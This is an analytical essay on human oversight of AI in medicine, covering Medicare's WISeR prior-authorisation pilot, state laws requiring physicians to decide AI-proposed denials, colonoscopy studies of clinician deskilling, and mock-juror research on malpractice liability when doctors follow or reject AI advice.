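Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to a limited set of services the agency considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. For these services, a doctor can either ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment.

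Technology companies review the requests. Their software compares the patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules and can help approve a request quickly, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. After a refusal, the treating doctor can discuss the case with a reviewer or resubmit the request with more evidence. Unlike the medical directors in ProPublica's account, these clinicians are supposed to have the patient's records in front of them.

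The agency pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for measures of quality. Critics object that this rewards refusals. Suppose a procedure costs $10,000, the company's share is 10 percent, and the software proposes 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 of the errors costs the company $60,000 in lost payments, plus her salary. The company would gain financially from her careful review only if the quality adjustment were worth more than both together. The fee therefore gives it little reason to hire careful reviewers, although it may still want them in order to keep its contract.

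To judge whether clinicians properly review refusals, it would help to know how often they overrule a proposed refusal and how often an independent doctor agrees with the refusals they sign. A high approval rate would be less useful, because software can approve the easy requests by itself.

### Laws that require a doctor

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. The law covers software tools in general, so an insurer would gain little by denying that its system is an "algorithm".

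Other states word the rule differently. Texas bars automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", though it is debatable whether this covers software that only proposes one. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement.

The California lawsuit gives some reason to doubt that requiring a physician is enough. The state already had such a requirement in 2022, when Cigna's doctors reportedly signed 300,000 denials in two months. ProPublica found similar rules in many states. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with the state's law. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx said that the company's lawyers had approved it.

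SB 1120 requires a doctor to consider the patient's history, which she cannot do without seeing it, and an access log can show whether she opened the file. An insurer whose doctors spend 9.5 seconds per claim could not comply. It would have to hire more doctors, refuse fewer claims or break the law. The figures for Cigna's nerve test suggest that paying claims would often be the cheapest option, so the law could help patients even if doctors got no better at spotting errors. Judge Drozd expected the older rule to lead to more paid claims too, though he relied on the patients' allegations.

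SB 1120's effect is much less certain if the doctor has a minute per case instead of a second. She could glance at the latest note and sign, and the log would look much the same as if she had thought about the case. The law sets no minimum time and does not ban productivity targets. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor measured this way falls behind if she stops to read a long history.

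A regulator could test for this by sending a random sample of signed refusals, including ones that nobody appealed, to doctors outside the insurer. If those doctors would have paid 10 percent of the claims, a sample of 1,000 would estimate that share to within about 2 percentage points. The regulator could then compare medical directors who have more time, or no targets, with those under pressure. It would also need to sample claims that medical directors paid against the software's advice, because an insurer could otherwise improve its score by paying every claim.

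## Whether clinicians keep the skill to overrule

Extra time and a complete file do little to help a reviewer, such as an insurer's doctor, who can no longer judge the case herself. Bainbridge argued that people keep the skill to take over from a machine only if they practise it. If software does most of the screening, a clinician's skill may have faded by the time the software makes a mistake.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates three risks and credits the distinction to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling means losing an ability. Never-skilling means never developing it, because the software did the work a trainee would have learned from. Mis-skilling means picking up a wrong habit or belief from the tool's errors. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who lets a language model list the possible causes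 of a patient's breathlessness and so never learns to tell heart trouble from lung trouble.

Researchers can detect deskilling only if they know how well doctors performed before the software arrived. For never-skilling, they have to compare doctors who trained with the software to those who trained without it. Mis-skilling is harder to establish because they would have to show that doctors keep making the software's mistakes after it is switched off. Most of the clinical evidence on all three comes from colonoscopy.

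### Four Polish endoscopy centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps as she withdraws it. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so she removes them. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

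*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced the same AI software in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the software then ran on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the roughly three months before the introduction with those from AI-free days in the three months after it. It left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

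Before the doctors had the software, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). After they got it, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent) on the days they worked without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the true loss could be slight or more than a third of the original rate.

The doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. They found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, but these numbers are too small to rule out a real decline in detection.

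### Objections to the Polish study

Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a comment calling the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

Patients in the second period were younger than those in the first (median age 59, compared with 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. But the second group also included more men, who have more adenomas than women. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). They could adjust only for what was in the records, and the reason for the patient's visit was missing in more than a third of cases.

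The centres also performed more diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and they used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since they had stopped screening, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel and cannot rule out that they hurried.

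One centre's rate fell much further than the others', from 39.7 to about 27.6 percent. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why this centre's rate fell the most. The combined rate of the other three centres also fell, from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, but chance alone could produce a fall of that size.

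A less prominent result is harder to explain by loss of skill alone. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also less than the 28.4 percent they found before they had any software. In an earlier randomised trial, the same system raised detection by about a fifth. If the later patients had been like the earlier ones and the doctors as good as before, the rate with AI should have been about 34 percent. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, it should have been about 27 percent, which is much closer to the observed rate.

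Careless doctors could produce the same pattern, because the software can only mark what the camera shows, and a doctor who inspects the bowel less thoroughly gets less help from it. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had been using it too and did worse than usual when it was off.

Skills can also change for unrelated reasons. The researchers reply that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. But that also weakens their own explanation, since it would be odd if three months of part-time AI use eroded a skill developed over 28 years. A drop in effort is more plausible, and the researchers suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor who looks less carefully on days without AI still has the skill, but her patients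 on those days don't benefit from it.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". Doctors may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel, which is harmful only if their hospital lets them lose the skills they need when the software fails. In the reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish team calls its work hypothesis-generating and says that the field needs clinical studies to determine whether the effect is genuine.

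### Two studies that found no loss

If the Polish doctors were only making less effort between AI sessions, they should have recovered once the software was gone. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens after doctors stop using AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

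| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did clearly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible.

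The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the software. Perhaps they never relied on it and so had little reason to lose skill. The researchers counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so they would have missed a decline that affected only the detection of smaller ones. The Polish figures for advanced adenomas would also fit such a decline.

A Japanese study challenges the Polish result more directly, because its doctors kept working both with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with software in half of its endoscopy rooms. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53. In the rooms without software, detection did not decline over the three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, and the weaker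 ones stayed about the same.

Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide some harm from the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial that welcomes the result, points out that the study covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. The editorial also states that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced doctors, but this cannot be right because all 19 doctors were veterans. The rooms with and without AI may also have received different kinds of patients. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. The Japanese team attributes the difference to factors it had not measured.

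These studies suggest that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill. They may lose some skill temporarily while they alternate between working with and without AI. One study supports this and one is evidence against it.

None of the three studies measured overruling directly. The researchers recorded what doctors found with the software off, not how often they noticed a polyp that it had failed to mark. If a doctor who would have caught 60 of 100 such omissions lost a fifth of her ability, roughly the Polish decline, she would catch 48. But she might catch far fewer while the software is on, because she is waiting for it to mark polyps. In another letter on the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they had AI. They worry particularly about flat, serrated polyps, which the software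 does less to help doctors find and which the Polish team left out of its main count.

### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports an editorial's warning that software could be a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it. The one direct comparison of this kind suggests the opposite.

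*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with detection software to three who had trained without it. Each had performed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also found more serrated lesions (12.5 percent compared with 7.1), which is some evidence against the worry that people who learn with the software see only what it marks.

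This study is less conclusive than its 6,000 patients suggest, because only six doctors took part and they were not randomly assigned to their training. If doctors' rates typically differ from the average by about five points, two random groups of three will differ by more than five points about one time in five. The AI-trained doctors may have been more careful to begin with. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer withdrawing the camera, though that time was missing for 38 percent of the examinations.

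A trainee could plausibly still learn from a box on a live video, because she sees the polyp itself when the software marks it, and after she removes it, a pathologist tells her what it was. The less experienced Norwegians, however, kept no measurable benefit after adjustment for changes in their patients. A language model that supplies a finished diagnosis gives a trainee much less to learn from than the box does, unless she also works out the answer herself.

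Outside endoscopy, the case for never-skilling rests mostly on argument. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which trainees who relied heavily on AI scored lower on critical thinking, but weaker trainees may turn to AI more often. They also cite a randomised trial in which medical students with an AI learning platform scored 84.5 in their courses, compared with 81.7 for the others. The students with the platform also studied over 40 percent longer each day, so it may have helped mainly by increasing their study time.

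There is even less evidence that doctors acquire lasting wrong habits. In many experiments, doctors abandoned a correct answer after bad advice, but few of these experiments tested what the same doctors did later without the advice. The closest example is probably the physicians who came to believe that a useless drug worked after seeing it paired with meaningless AI labels.

### What surveys can show

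A doctor would have trouble noticing a decline as large as the Polish one in her own work. The 19 doctors averaged about 34 colonoscopies each on AI-free days, so a six-point fall means each doctor found adenomas in about two fewer patients over three months. For the same reason, surveys of what clinicians fear or expect are poor evidence of what has happened to their skills. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a survey in which 95.5 percent of endoscopists expected AI to benefit their practice. Some respondents to another survey, described in the limbic, worried about over-reliance and about new doctors not learning to spot polyps, which could happen even if AI does benefit practice.

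Surveys are better at measuring preparation than skill. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports on a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 American clinicians. In the past year, 89 percent had used AI for work, but only 20 percent had ever had formal training in it, so at least 69 percent had used it without such training. Much of this use is modest, such as looking up medications, though 53 percent of primary care doctors had used AI to review test results or images. The gap between use and training is a reason to test what clinicians can do, but it does not prove that they work badly, especially as the training tested so far has not stopped wrong advice from misleading them.

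In a companion survey of 5,330 adults, 56 percent were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override them, and only 9 percent wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. In other words, many patients accept the software because they assume their doctor can correct it.

### Practice without AI, audits and test cases

Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular "AI-off" practice, either in routine work or on a simulator. Levartovsky and Kopylov want the same for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. Neither letter cites a trial of the idea, and the Polish study offers it little support. After the software arrived, the doctors in that study still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI. If the decline in their detection was real, this practice did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors had a similar mix of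 work with and without AI, and their detection did not decline, but there was no group that always used AI to compare them with, so it is unclear whether the AI-free rooms protected them.

Practice may only help if it includes feedback. On an ordinary day without AI, a doctor never learns which polyps she missed. On a simulator or a set of recorded cases, she could find out at once, and no patient would lose the software's help. Keeping that help matters most for beginners' patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about eight more patients per 100 with the software on, while the experienced doctors' patients would have lost nothing without it.

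Liu and colleagues recommend that trainees state their own diagnosis before they see the software's, which would give them practice on every case. Answering first did little to protect radiologists from wrong advice in the moment, but it could still preserve their skill over the years. Testing that would take a different kind of experiment, with years of follow-up.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This would work for a department but hardly for an individual doctor. A comparison needs about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 820 from after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. A doctor who performed unaided colonoscopies as often as the Polish doctors did would take six years to complete the second set.

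Blinded test cases, planted in ordinary work as described earlier, avoid the wait and the problem of changing patients, because every doctor can get the same ones. In colonoscopy, recorded clips would test whether a doctor recognises a polyp but not whether she steers the camera to it. Test cases can also improve a doctor's skill, but only if she learns her results. To find out whether AI-off practice works, a hospital could randomly assign half of its doctors to it and give both halves the same test cases a year later.

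## Who is blamed when doctor and software disagree

A doctor with the skill to overrule the software may still hesitate if she expects to be sued for being wrong. Following the software is also legally risky, because the software may be wrong. Courts have decided very few cases of either kind, so most of the evidence on which mistake is riskier comes from experiments with mock jurors.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

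Suppose a radiologist misses a bleed on a brain scan. The patient suffers the same harm whether she followed software that wrongly labelled the scan normal or rejected software that correctly flagged the bleed.

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Most arguments are about the breach, and a wrong decision is not a breach in itself. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the English test. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, a judge can reject even a common practice if the opinion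 supporting it has no logical basis.

If the radiologist followed a wrong "normal" label, her defence depends on what she did before she agreed with it. If she examined the scan properly and the bleed was faint, she can argue that a competent colleague might have missed it too. If she relied on the label without opening the scan, she would need experts to say that responsible radiologists work that way, and a judge could still find the practice illogical. Following software is riskier when it recommends something unusual. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), Richard Anderson, who runs a large American malpractice insurer, warns that doctors take a legal risk if they follow AI advice that departs from the standard of care.

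If she rejected a correct flag, her reading may still have been reasonable, but she will have to explain why she discounted the warning. Berz notes that English courts expect a doctor who departs from an established protocol to explain why, and may infer negligence if she has no explanation. If the hospital's protocol told her to look again at every flagged region, a short note on why she took this region for an artefact could matter a great deal.

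Blame is harder to assign when the software is right more often than doctors. Berz cites Froomkin and colleagues, who expect malpractice law to require the use of such software once it is demonstrably better. She disagrees, because a doctor can infer little about a particular patient from the software's average accuracy and often cannot tell how it reached its answer. She would recognise a duty to rely on AI only where an institution has endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge its output. Her argument is a good defence for a doctor with a specific reason to doubt the software, but it is less convincing without one, because the doctor's own record is also only an average and patients might do better if the doctor deferred.

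### Suing the hospital or the software company

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it buys software that nobody has tested on patients like its own or gives radiologists too little time to check the output. But it is not liable for software in the way it is for staff because, as Berz points out, AI systems are proprietary tools, not employees.

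In a product liability claim, the patient sues the maker and has to show that the product was defective. In many legal systems, the patient does not have to show that anyone was careless. Proving a defect can still be hard, because even good software misses some cancers, and a single miss is not obviously a defect. The patient may have to show that the software did worse than the company promised or that the company concealed a weakness, and the company holds most of that evidence.

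An injured patient could be unable to sue anyone successfully. If the doctor was reasonably careful, the hospital chose and monitored the software properly, and the software made no more errors than its maker had disclosed, then the doctor, the hospital and the maker all have a defence.

### One man's heart screening

Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) cites experts who say malpractice law has few established precedents for AI. Anderson has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits. He says in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that there are established ways to sue doctors and hospitals but almost no precedent for holding AI accountable.

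One of the few relevant cases concerns much simpler software. In 2015, Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect, had his heart screened at a clinic in Alabama. According to the judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, published on Justia, the clinic sent its test measurements to HeartWise, a company whose software marked each result "normal" or "abnormal". The software marked his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors had reviewed the software's report, but he testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images before Sampson died.

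In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against the developer, HeartWise, for several reasons, but revived a fraud claim over how the company had described its programme. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, is therefore only partly right that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The court also sent the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors back to the lower court, because nobody had properly presented them there. Nearly eight years after Sampson's death, no court had decided whether his doctors should have looked at the images.

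### The missed bleed and the missed cancer

In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge such mistakes. According to 2 Minute Medicine, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. One had no AI, and in the other four the AI had either found or missed the abnormality, with or without information about its error rate.

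When the AI found an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9 percent of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7 percent in the lung-cancer case. Both shares were lower when the AI also missed the abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) puts the lower share at half for the brain bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged the brain-bleed case, about 130 for each version. With groups of that size, the true gap in the brain-bleed case could plausibly be from 11 to 34 percentage points.

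Disagreement with the software seems to hurt the radiologist more than agreement helps her. According to the podcast Code & Cure, she got little protection from blame when the AI had also missed the finding.

Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient. When both the doctor and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to one-third once they learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. Perhaps the rate reminded them that misses are unavoidable, or suggested that this bleed was hard to see.

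Jurors who were told the software's error rates also judged radiologists less harshly for rejecting a correct flag. A juror who knows that most flags in screening are false can see that a good radiologist has to reject many of them and can wrongly reject one without being careless.

### Credit for reading the scan twice

In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues had 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged (Penn State, *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). In one version, he read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, he read it first without AI and then again with the flag. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice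 Liability*, 2026).

Nearly 75 percent of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, and 53 percent when he read it twice. The extra reading did not help the patient, and one could even argue that the radiologist who read the scan twice did worse, since he missed the same bleed both times. Participants evidently gave him credit for forming his own opinion first.

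If real jurors reason in the same way, radiologists have a legal motive to examine the images themselves instead of rubber-stamping the software's result. But a radiologist could treat the first reading as a formality. Participants assumed it was genuine, whereas a patient's lawyer would ask how long it lasted. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein accepted that reading twice takes longer and said that each practice would have to weigh the time against the lower liability.

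### Does standard treatment protect the doctor?

Lawyers have traditionally expected doctors to be safest from liability when they provide standard care, whatever the software recommends. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

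Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023, and with German doctors in 2023 and 2024. Germany is a useful comparison because its courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case, while American juries hear experts hired by each side.

Both papers mainly compare doctors who accepted a recommendation with doctors who rejected the same one. But a doctor who rejects the recommendation also gives a different dose, so grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received is more informative.

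| Who judged | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Nonstandard dose, as AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for German doctors in the fourth column, evidently a misprint.)

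In 2020, the doctor lost 1.22 points for going against the AI, whichever dose she gave, but only 0.68 for giving the nonstandard dose. Participants therefore cared more about whether she had followed the software than whether she had given standard care. They were most lenient towards doctors who had followed advice that turned out to be wrong.

Three years later, the penalty for an American doctor who went against the AI was only 0.42 points. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two samples also came from different survey panels, and the researchers excluded about a third of participants from the first and almost half from the second. German doctors barely penalised a colleague who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice, and the 0.24-point difference could easily be due to chance. They penalised a colleague more for giving the nonstandard dose when the AI had recommended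 the standard one.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not stop doctors from using AI. The same evidence indicates that liability may discourage doctors from rejecting the AI's advice.

### Why fear of lawsuits leads to more tests

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, *The BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If he accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If he overrides it, he has to document his reasons and reassure the patient, and he may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the software was right.

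Patients sometimes see the flag too. In a panel discussion reported in ynet's *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI*, the Israeli radiologist Jacob Sosna described a woman who went home after a brain scan and read in the hospital's online portal that the AI system had found an aneurysm. She rushed to another hospital's emergency department, where the finding proved false. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer could later find them. It also cites a survey of breast radiologists in which over 52 percent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

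Suppose a radiologist considers 200 flags false and is right about 199 of them. If she overrides them all, she spares 199 patients a follow-up scan and misses one cancer. If she orders all 200 scans, she runs almost no legal risk, and the patients and their insurers bear the cost. She may believe 199 needless scans are too many for one cancer, but fear of a lawsuit gives her a reason to order them anyway. Bernstein worries about this kind of "defensive medicine".

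The same fear of being sued discourages doctors from approving the software's output when it labels a scan normal. A doctor who overrides that label and orders a test that finds nothing will rarely be sued, whereas half of the mock jurors blamed the radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had also missed. Liability therefore favours more testing whatever the software reports, and encourages approval only when the software flags a problem. If radiologists approve normal labels without checking the scans, the reason is more likely lack of time than fear of being sued.

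Tobia and colleagues point out that legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. Suppose jurors would blame 73 percent of doctors who rejected right advice and 50 percent of those who followed wrong advice, as in the brain-bleed case. A doctor would then lower her legal risk by rejecting advice whenever this reduced the chance of harm by about a third or more. If she is confident that the software is wrong, she is usually safer acting on her own judgement.

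### From mock jurors to real trials

Participants in these experiments read a short description and answered without hearing expert witnesses, seeing the scan or discussing the case with other jurors. The facts they were given also favoured the patient, who had certainly suffered harm. In the chemotherapy experiments, participants also read that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which a real patient would have to prove.

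The shares of people who found a breach therefore poorly predict how often doctors would lose. The differences between versions are more reliable because the researchers assigned people to versions at random, but a trial could make those differences larger or smaller. For example, if 12 jurors formed their opinions independently and each had a 72.9 percent chance of siding with the patient, about 92 percent of juries would start with a majority for the patient. At 50 percent, only 39 percent would, so a 23-point gap between individuals would become a gap of more than 50 points between juries.

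In a real trial, though, the doctor's lawyer would probably tell the jury how often the software raises false alarms. The versions of the *NEJM AI* case that disclosed error rates may therefore be closer to a real trial, and participants were more lenient in them. Opposing experts could also argue about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and jurors might give that question more weight than the software's flag.

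Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Tobia and colleagues argue that mock-juror experiments are still informative, because lawyers settle according to what they expect a jury to do. Doctors who read about the experiments may also change their behaviour, even if real juries would have treated them leniently.

### Who should answer

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, said in 2024 that the physician is ultimately responsible for decisions made with AI. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), the federation convened a workgroup in October 2026 to start drafting recommendations for boards that oversee the use of clinical AI.

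Madeleine Clare Elish, who also co-wrote the study of Duke's sepsis nurses, gave critics of this position the phrase "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers, even when the operator had little control over what happened. Bettelheim quotes a similar finding in medicine from Johns Hopkins researchers, who wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because people assumed that the operator controlled how the technology was used.

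Lawton and colleagues' "liability sink" concerns the legal costs. An injured patient will usually sue the doctor who signed the decision, or the doctor's employer. The doctor or employer then bears the full cost unless they can recover some of it from the software company. To do that, they might have to prove a defect in a product they cannot inspect, under a contract that leaves every decision to clinicians.

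Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to relying on clinician review for safety, as well as to the blame it places on clinicians. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. That safeguard depends on busy clinicians being able to care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. The experiments with planted errors give good reason to doubt that they can. However, the thyroid example is not a clear case of a crumple zone, because the endocrinologist has examined the nodule himself and can act on what he saw. He has control, though he may face consequences for using it.

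In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants vendors to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals, insurers and vendors to answer for harm when they require doctors to use a particular product. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy would also protect doctors who choose not to use a tool or decline to follow its recommendation. In AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), physicians ranked clear liability rules first among regulatory measures that would build their trust in AI.

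The AMA also wants doctors to keep their authority. Under a framework it released with the Digital Medicine Society, physicians remain ultimately responsible for decisions, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes another AMA framework, from October 2026, which bases each party's accountability on its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a doctor who had the images and enough time but did not look at them should bear part of the blame.

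Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems' performance, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

### The case for keeping clinicians liable

The clinician is often the last person who can prevent harm. She can examine the patient, notice that the software used an old test result, or order another scan. If she is not liable for approving a wrong output, she has one less reason to check it. A patient also finds it easier to argue about what one doctor did than to prove a defect in a statistical model, so protecting doctors from liability could leave some patients without compensation unless vendors or hospitals have to pay instead.

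Liat Nadai Arad, who manages the iNextData innovation programme at Ichilov hospital in Tel Aviv, told the panel reported by ynet that responsibility ultimately falls on the doctor and that she hopes it stays that way. But she thought it unfair to give doctors AI tools without training or a clear account of what the system cannot do.

Holding a doctor liable can prevent an error only if she could have caught it by being more careful. If she has 15 seconds per scan, or if the error comes from data she cannot see, the threat of a lawsuit does not give her more time or information. Malpractice insurance also weakens the threat, since the insurer pays most of the damages. None of the experiments tested whether doctors who expect to be liable catch more of the software's errors.

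### What each rule would reward

| Who answers for the harm | Behaviour it would reward | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician, for every final decision | Examining cases and recording reasons | Unnecessary tests after false flags |
| Not the clinician, if she used the tool as intended or declined to follow it | Overriding flags she thinks are wrong | Less reason to check before approving |
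| The hospital, if it requires the tool | Testing software and giving staff time to review it | Calling the tool optional while expecting everyone to use it |
| The vendor, for harmful errors | Better software | More false flags, because missed diseases cost more |
| Each party according to its control | Fixing whatever it can fix | Longer and more expensive lawsuits |

The effect of the AMA's shield would depend heavily on the words "as intended". If a product's instructions require the doctor to examine every scan herself, a doctor who approves the output without looking at the scan has not used the product as intended and would lose the protection. If the instructions allow her to rely on a "normal" label, the shield would protect her even when she rubber-stamps the result. Vendors write the instructions and could protect themselves by requiring a more thorough review than any hospital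 has time for.

Hospitals decide how much time radiologists have for each scan. Suppose a hospital allows one minute, and a second minute would catch six more cancers in every 10,000 scans. At $300 an hour, the extra time would cost about $50,000. If each missed cancer costs whoever is liable $100,000 on average, catching those six would save $600,000. A hospital that has to pay the damages therefore has a strong reason to pay for the extra minute, but a radiologist who has to pay them doesn't set the schedule.

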